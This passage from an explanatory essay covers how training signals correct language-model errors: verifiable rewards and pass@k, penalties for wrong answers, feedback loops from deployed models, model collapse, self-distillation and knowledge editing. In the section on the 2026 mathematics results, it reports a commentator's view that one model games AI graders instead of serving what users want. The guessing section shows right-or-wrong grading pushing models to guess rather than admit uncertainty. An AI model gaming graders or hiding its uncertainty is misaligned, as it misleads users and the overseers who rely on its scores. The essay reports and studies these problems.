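In mathematics and programming, a program can often supply the signal. It compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Flattery earns nothing. In GRPO, a common training method of this kind, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program gives every answer an "advantage":

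advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model can't learn anything from a problem like this. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. The check is accurate, but it gives almost no guidance on errors the model makes nearly every time. Training on easier problems may still help with those errors, if what the model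 learns carries over.

A single score for a whole answer also doesn't show which step was wrong, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes. Rewarding the final answer doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning points clearly to its answer or that the answer depends on that reasoning, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which measures both.

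### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% success rate per attempt gives an expected pass@256 of about 92%.

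Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model no longer solves B.

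Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
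| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Because 256 attempts leave plenty of room for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that the untrained model, or base model, had solved. In one set of 25 problems, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is close to impossible. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the 19 problems that a trained model could solve were all among the 23 that its base model could solve. They concluded that the base model sets the limit of what current reinforcement learning can achieve. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they tested.

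Their evidence that training fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than their evidence that training narrows that range. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 821 problems, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. Liu, Diao and colleagues disputed this limit in *ProRL* (2025), which Cai and colleagues cite as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range.

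Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and picked out 20 that it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle twice. The average share of competition problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. With the teacher's solutions, results for individual models and tests ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 24. The models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve, but the number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so they no longer solved 38 that the base models had. A later section discusses such losses.

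By October 2026 the dispute had not ended, but researchers could measure more precisely what training changes within an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

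| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with every answer starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own most likely token where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that training only makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured. They are consistent with the base model already having much of the ability, since it could complete solutions after being steered at a few points. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that the loss of range is partly avoidable. However, the mixture needs more computation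 per attempt because it runs both models at every step.

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, but they all found that automatic checks are good at turning occasional success into frequent success. This is a real correction for anyone who gets only one answer. The checks are much less dependable on problems the model never solves, unless training on other problems carries over or a teacher provides a first success.

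### The mathematics results of 2026 and the limits of checking

The largest models have achieved more. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

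A model that solves open problems is doing more than repeating solutions from its training text. The results do not show how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning. Finding out would require comparing it with the same model before that training, with many attempts allowed at each problem. The source of the ability matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a computer can check some proofs. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is already useful if a checker can pick out the valid proof, but without a checker someone has to find it by hand. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

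Many tasks have no such checker. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The difference in training signals would help explain such a gap. A proof is either valid or not, but the quality of a business plan depends on what the client wanted and may not become clear for years. But open-ended work is also harder to score, so some of the apparent gap may reflect progress that is hard to measure.

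One model released that month seems to show the gap within a single system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is good at producing answers that an AI grader will score highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the company had more work to do on making its new models pleasant to work with. AI graders extend automatic scoring to open-ended tasks, but they bring back the problem of over-optimisation because training can exploit the graders' errors.

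### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a checker that is right about every answer can teach a model to guess. It can do this when "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, as on the tests described in the first section. Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best response on such a test, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

The same rule has the same effect in reinforcement learning. Suppose one answer in a GRPO group is a lucky guess, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". The lucky guess gets a positive advantage. The three "I don't know" answers get the same negative advantage as the four wrong ones, so training makes the model less likely to say "I don't know".

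Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so an answer earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%. The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but under its own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of zero means no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

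"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating a confidence threshold in each question. The best policy is then to answer when confidence exceeds the stated figure, whatever that figure is. The paper also recommends including the penalty for wrong answers in the main benchmarks. It argues that a few separate tests for false answers would change little while the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing.

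The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a penalty of 3 makes the model lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A model may therefore have the information it needs to express uncertainty before later training teaches it not to use that information.

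A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false birthday, but it cannot teach the model the correct date. Even errors about facts that follow no pattern can be avoided in this way. Kalai and colleagues note that a system which answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make up an answer.

### How often leading models guess

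*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of this kind. It asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. Its net score counts right answers, subtracts wrong ones and gives refusals zero, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted it did not know.

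The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives those for Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The medium-effort figure comes from the benchmark's own page. "Effort" is a setting for how much work a model does before answering.

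| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in the best current models. The rates do not show what causes the differences, because they contain no information about how each developer scored uncertain answers in training. Training cannot fully explain the differences, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate changes with the effort setting.

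A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, appears to guess often. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it did not get right. If it had said "I don't know" instead of giving those wrong answers, its net score would have been 79. But a model can make that gain only if it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

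## Retraining on data the model has influenced

Once a model is in use, its output can affect the data that its developers later train it on. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and then trains its next model on the outcome. The second premise, that the training signal distinguishes correct predictions from errors, is harder to meet here because the bank's records do not show what would have happened without the prediction.

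### Stable but not best

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that resulted from deploying the previous one, then deploys it. A model is stable if retraining on the data that results from its own deployment returns the same model.

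Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest that the distribution can shift per unit of change in the weights.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best weights.
- β is the most that the gradient can change per unit of change in the weights or the data.

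Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges to that point if εβ/γ is below 1. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose drivers crowd onto a road when an app predicts less than a 50% chance of congestion, and avoid it otherwise. After a prediction of 0%, the road is congested, so retraining raises the prediction to 100%. Drivers then avoid the road, and retraining lowers the prediction to 0% again.

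The condition is easier to meet when only some of the data react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least half the data never react, the condition allows twice the sensitivity to the model. The data that don't react may still drift for outside reasons, which moves the stable point.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that it produces itself. In an invented example, a shop's model decides how prominently to display a product, θ. The display costs θ²/2 and earns θz, where z is customers' interest, so the loss is θ²/2 − θz. A more prominent display also makes customers more interested, and the mean of z is 1 + 0.25θ. For any fixed distribution of interest, the best θ equals the mean of z, so each retraining sets θ to the mean interest that the previous display produced.

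| Display θ | Mean interest it produces | Loss when deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.31 | −0.86 |
| 1.3125 | 1.33 | −0.88 |
| 1.33 (stable point) | 1.33 | −0.89 |
| 2 (best) | 1.5 | −1 |

Here ε is 0.25 and both γ and β are 1, so retraining converges quickly, but it settles on a smaller display than the best one, θ = 2. Each round treats interest as fixed and leaves out the extra interest that a larger display would create. To find the best display, the shop would have to try different sizes and measure how customers respond.

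When a model has little influence on its data, the stable point must be close to the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the shop's display can range from 0 to 2, L is 2 and the distance can be at most 1. The actual distance is 0.67.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with stronger influence, the stable point can even be the worst choice available. Suppose nobody wants the product unless they see it, so that mean interest is 0.75θ. The best display is θ = 2, with a loss of −1. Retraining from there lowers θ to 1.5, then to 1.13, and eventually to zero. The first update lowers the loss on the data already collected from −1 to −1.125, but once deployed, the new model has a loss of −0.56. Further retraining raises the loss to zero, the worst possible value.

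### When mistakes become labels

A model can also corrupt the labels used to retrain it. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 48 hours. If it flags a patient who could survive, doctors may switch to palliative care and the patient may die. The hospital's records then make the prediction look correct, and retraining on them reinforces the mistake.

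Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case, and the model wrongly flags 19% of the other 900. If every false alarm leads to a death, the records will show 271 deaths instead of 100. They will also show no false alarms, so a developer who relies on them will think the model is doing well.

Adam and colleagues simulated this process with about 31,000 records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year until 2019, changing the label to "died" after each false alarm. The alarm threshold that maximised a standard accuracy score at the start gave a false-alarm rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, scored slightly worse at first but gave better predictions on average after 2002. When the initial rate was 20%, large networks deteriorated much faster than a linear model because they could fit the false labels more closely.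 Without the label changes, the largest network eventually did better than the linear model.

Frequent updates did more harm than rare ones only when each update used a recent window of data instead of all the data collected so far. With a window, the original records eventually dropped out, so false labels made up a larger share of the training data. Short windows can therefore make this problem worse, even though they help a model follow drift.

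The most effective remedy was to retrain without any of the patients the model had flagged. Giving less weight to examples that conflicted with a small set of clean data came second, though it slowed learning when there were no false labels to remove. A less demanding method, which adjusts the model's probabilities for its known false-alarm rate, also helped. Finding individual false labels was much harder. On a separate set of credit records, none of the three detection methods tested did better than chance.

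Human correction helped more than the number of corrections would suggest. When people corrected a random half of the mistakes, a false-alarm rate of 20% did considerably less damage than a rate of 10% with no corrections, although similar numbers of false labels entered the data at first. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate by removing only borderline mistakes, whereas random correction also catches some confident ones.

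The main simulations overstate how fast a real hospital's model would deteriorate, because they assume the worst case, in which doctors follow every false alarm and the patient always dies. But the usual precaution, running a model without showing doctors its predictions, would miss the problem because the predictions would not affect treatment. Hospitals also face the opposite problem, which Adam and colleagues leave aside. If a correct warning leads doctors to save a patient, the records make the warning look wrong.

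### Model collapse

Text from language models ends up on the web, where developers collect data to train later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Over several generations, perplexity on the original text rose from about 20 to 28.

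Rare material disappears first. If a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each of 1,000 generated examples, there is a 37% chance that none will contain it. A next model that copied the frequencies in its data would never produce the phrase, and neither would its successors. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "model collapse" for both this loss of rare material and the eventual narrowing of the output. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

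Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers normally keep old data when they add new data. They mathematically compared keeping the old data with discarding it for linear regression, where each generation fits a line to data that earlier generations produced. The table gives each generation's error as a multiple of the first model's.

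| Generation | Latest output only, same amount each time | Latest output only, growing amount | All data kept, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When developers keep all earlier data, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training data. Its random errors therefore shift the result by 1/i as much as they would if it supplied all the data, and add 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If developers instead train on a growing amount of purely generated data, the terms are 1/i and their sum grows without limit.

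Experiments with small language models agreed with the theory. The models' loss rose over the generations when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. For models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Adding fresh real data in every round also limits the damage. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses this arrangement for a type of image generator. In the simplest version, the model estimates a single average. If a share α of each training set is fresh and the rest comes from the previous model, the new estimate inherits a fraction 1 − α of the old error and adds some sampling noise. By the same steps as for the wandering threshold, the error variance settles at 1/(α(2 − α)) times the variance from training on real data alone. This multiple is 5.3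 for a 10% share and 1.3 for a 50% share, and the variance grows without limit if there is no fresh data.

Other results look less hopeful. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that in its setting, collapse persists in any mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can be enough to stop progress. These results conflict less with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result than they seem to, because the definitions of collapse differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for extra error that remains however much of the same mixture a developer adds. A model can therefore avoid unlimited growth in error and still have this error floor.

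The effect of training on synthetic text depends heavily on how developers make the text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from keywords or outlines did notably worse, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. A rephrased page still carries information from the original page, whereas the content of a generated textbook comes mostly from the model that wrote it. The study covered only one round of training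 on synthetic text, so it can't show what many rounds would do.

A model can do well even without training on ordinary text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that the company PleIAs trained entirely on synthetic questions, reasoning and answers based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A version with 600 million weights beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. The other two had also received extra training in answering questions. The model trained on synthetic data got its facts from the articles and its examples of reasoning from a much stronger model, so it was not learning from its own output.

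### Filtering a model's own output

A model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and chance, so training on unselected output adds no new information about the task. Training on output can help if something outside the model, such as the automatic checks described in the previous section, selects the better answers. The new information then comes from the result of the check on each answer.

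Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly and is retrained on the answers that pass a checker, which passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones pass, so 79% of the new training data is correct. If the retrained model reproduces that mixture and the checker's mistakes are random, a second round raises the figure to 97%. If the checker passed right and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 30%.

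Mistakes that the checker always misses, however, become slightly more common relative to right answers with each round, because the checker rejects some right answers. Like reinforcement learning, filtering can't help with a question that the model never answers correctly. Results on collapse are similar. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a finding that effective enough verification of synthetic data can reduce collapse, while *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites one that biased selection can speed it up.

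### Learning from a better-informed copy

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself. This can add information if the copy sees something that the learner does not. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the following method:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the question and an expert's answer. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how likely every possible next token is.
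3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

As in DAgger, the corrections apply to situations that the student itself reaches. The new information comes from the expert's answer, and the method relies on the model's ability to learn from that answer in context. In one test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration to follow.

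The method can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that took place after the model's training data ended. At first the model answered none of the test questions correctly. After self-distillation it got every detail right on 89% of them, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 91% for a model that could look up the right article each time. The new knowledge must therefore have come from the articles. On science questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights but 7 points better for one with 14 billion, probably because larger models make better use of a demonstration.

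In mathematics, the source of the improvement is harder to identify, because a model may already be able to solve a problem in another way. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with teachers given different information. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points when the teacher was given a polished solution, 1.8 points when the teacher was given only the problem, and 1.7 points when the teacher was given the answer to a different problem. The extra benefit of the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

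*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found a similar pattern in two of three sizes of the same model. The 4-billion-weight teacher solved 64% of a set of hard problems when given a worked solution, compared with 1% without one. Yet when students answered without a separate block of reasoning, those whose teachers had only the problem outscored those whose teachers also had the solution, by 15 points at 4 billion weights and 9 points at 8 billion. There was no clear difference at the smallest size.

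These teachers ran in a "thinking" mode, meant for reasoning at length before answering, while the students answered directly. Qiu and Agarwal attribute the largest gains to this difference. Such training adds no outside information about the problems, but it can let the model use in one mode an ability it already has in another. When the teacher and student used the same mode and neither had the solution, their probabilities were identical, so the student had nothing to learn from the teacher.

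Showing the teacher a worked solution can still improve the student's accuracy. With the teacher and student copies both in thinking mode, standard self-distillation lowered the students' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points over 100 training steps. A modified method, which reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from having seen the solution, raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

Qiu and Agarwal also combined a better-informed teacher with a filter. The teacher used the solution to correct the student's mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on the corrections that passed a check. The student became better at predicting these corrections, but not reliably better at recovering from mistakes on its own. The test was small, and the original model already solved about 90% of the test questions, which left little room for improvement.

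## Whether a correction extends beyond the examples trained on

The third premise requires a correction to extend beyond the examples trained on to other errors of the same kind. It should not extend further, or it will worsen answers that were right.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Frankfurt, and its developers fine-tune it on examples that say Berlin. The table shows three possible results.

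| Question | Correction memorised | Error class fixed | Change spread too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Germany? | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Which river runs through Germany's capital? | Main (wrong) | Spree | Spree |
| Where is the European Central Bank? | Frankfurt | Frankfurt | Berlin (wrong) |

Suppose a model is retrained to name Berlin instead of Frankfurt as Germany's capital. If it has only memorised the correction, it still relies on Frankfurt when a question depends on the capital without asking for it. For example, when asked which river runs through Germany's capital, it names the Main instead of the Spree. The same model can also apply the correction too broadly and answer Berlin where Frankfurt was right.

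### How far an edit reaches

Model editing allows precise tests because it changes one fact at a time. In a simplified picture, part of each layer of a language model works like a lookup table. A list of numbers k, which represents a question, goes in. A table of weights W multiplies it, and the result, Wk, represents the answer. To get a different answer v*, an editing method can change the weights as follows:

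new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v*. For any other question j, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (k·j)/(k·k). If j and k have nothing in common, k·j is zero and the answer stays the same. If k·j is half as large as k·k, the output changes by half as much as it does for k. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the network's representations of two questions are, which may have little to do with whether the questions are logically related. The question about the river could keep its old answer while the question about the bank gets a new one.

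Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits reach the facts that follow from them. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question then check the result:

- Who is Carminowe's sibling?
- What is the profession of Prince's sibling?
- Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who was Prince)?
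- Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)?
- Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling?
- Is his mother still the same person?

Only the first four of the six answers should change. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models. The edits almost always carried over to other names for the same person. But after edits with ROME, a method that makes small changes of the kind shown above, GPT-2 correctly answered only 27% of the questions about logical consequences and 38% of those that combined the edit with another fact.

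In most of the failures, the edit changed the model's answer about a related fact without correcting it. In samples of 200 failures per model and method, at least 68% of the answers had changed to a different wrong answer or to a non-answer such as "unknown".

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 29 percentage points on Llama and by more than 10 on another model. The models could often work out the consequences of a fact when it was in the prompt, but editing the fact into their weights didn't make them do so.

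### Damage to other facts

Cohen and colleagues also found that edits were less likely to extend to a fact's logical consequences when the fact was about a well-known subject. When they used ROME to edit the model GPT-J, accuracy on those consequences was 54% for randomly chosen facts and 6% for popular ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse problem, in which an update damages facts that should stay the same.

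They built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and things, checked against the database Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and a fact is popular if many other facts have the same answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a true fact and a plausible false replacement, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France.
2. Fine-tune a model on 150 questions and answers that state the replacement, mixed with 500 others meant to protect the rest of its knowledge. The method, LoRA, trains small additional tables of weights and leaves the original ones frozen.
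3. Ask about facts one to five steps away from the changed one, using only questions that the model answered correctly before.
4. Count the share of answers that have become wrong, called the flip rate.

Across four recent open models with 2 to 31 billion weights, 36% of about 139,000 answers flipped. The rate ranged from 21% for the largest model, Gemma-4-31B, to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, whether the updated fact was popular or rare. Updates to popular facts also tended to do more damage than updates to rare facts, though this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

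Confusion between similar names explains little of this, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the total, although their flip rate was 64%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the network's internal pathways with other facts. In the three models they examined, updates to popular facts disturbed the processing of immediate neighbours more, but the results for more distant neighbours were mixed.

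This study considered only facts that the models already answered correctly, and even a well-established fact can hinder an update. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict earlier research, which found that rare facts are harder for models to learn and retain.

The researchers also tested a remedy, penalising the model during the update for changing its predictions on 100 unrelated questions, which they called anchors. The table shows the flip rates for one set of updates to Qwen3.5-9B.

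| Anchors | One step away | Five steps away | Average over five distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random facts | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare facts | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular facts | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Popular anchors worked best, and even five of them helped. But two thirds of the answers still flipped, and the rate fell only slowly with distance. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B was trained without anchors on 100 updates at once and lost 90% of its correct answers, even though the updates and test questions shared no entities. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the training as a whole rather than spreading through connections between facts, although Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of unrelated questions to check for general damage.

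The design may also exaggerate the harm an ordinary correction would do, because a false capital of France conflicts with much of what the model has learned, while a true one should fit. Some of the nearest flips may even follow logically from the false fact. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on one fact can damage many others, but its flip rates are not estimates of the damage from routine retraining on true facts.

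Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, avoided conflicts with existing knowledge by teaching models about invented concepts, but similar concepts still interfered with one another. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 alongside the 100 least similar. Some learning did help with later training. For example, learning which concepts belong to which categories made it easier to learn synonyms and antonyms afterwards.

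### Facts learned in one direction

In a well-known early case, a model trained on new facts failed to learn even their most obvious consequence. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded 30 ways. The model could name the person from the description 97% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but almost never when they put the name first. In the name-first case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

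The same problem seemed to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities on a list, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the training text contained. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt.

The reversal curse depends partly on the training objective, although for a time many researchers treated it as a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right. On one reversal task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, reached about 80% while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved reversal by training models on text in both directions.

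Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that never states the reversed fact. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a model with a billion weights went from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks. Their proof for a one-layer network relies on the tendency of training to find weights that are small by a measure called the nuclear norm. A much simplified version uses a table of four association strengths:

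| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | a | 1 |
| Question about Bob | x | b |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires the 1. If nothing else is required, a and b are zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. The added sentences require a and b to be 1 as well. For x up to 1, the norm is then √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x = 1, so the model learns the reverse association.

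A model that performs well on reversals may have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a remedy that hides words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, accuracy rose from near zero to 45% for one type of model and 86% for another. It fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the test would ask for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts or of other facts about the same subject, which suggests that the models stored the two separately. The researchers looked only for simple, linear connections, so a more complicated link remains possible.

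The reversal curse is therefore avoidable, but most of the remedies depend on developers knowing that users will ask about a fact in reverse and training for it. Developers would need another remedy for a kind of consequence they hadn't thought of.

### Working out the consequences before training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts in its prompt with fine-tuning it on them. They wrote facts that no model could have seen, mostly in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then answered questions about what followed from these facts.

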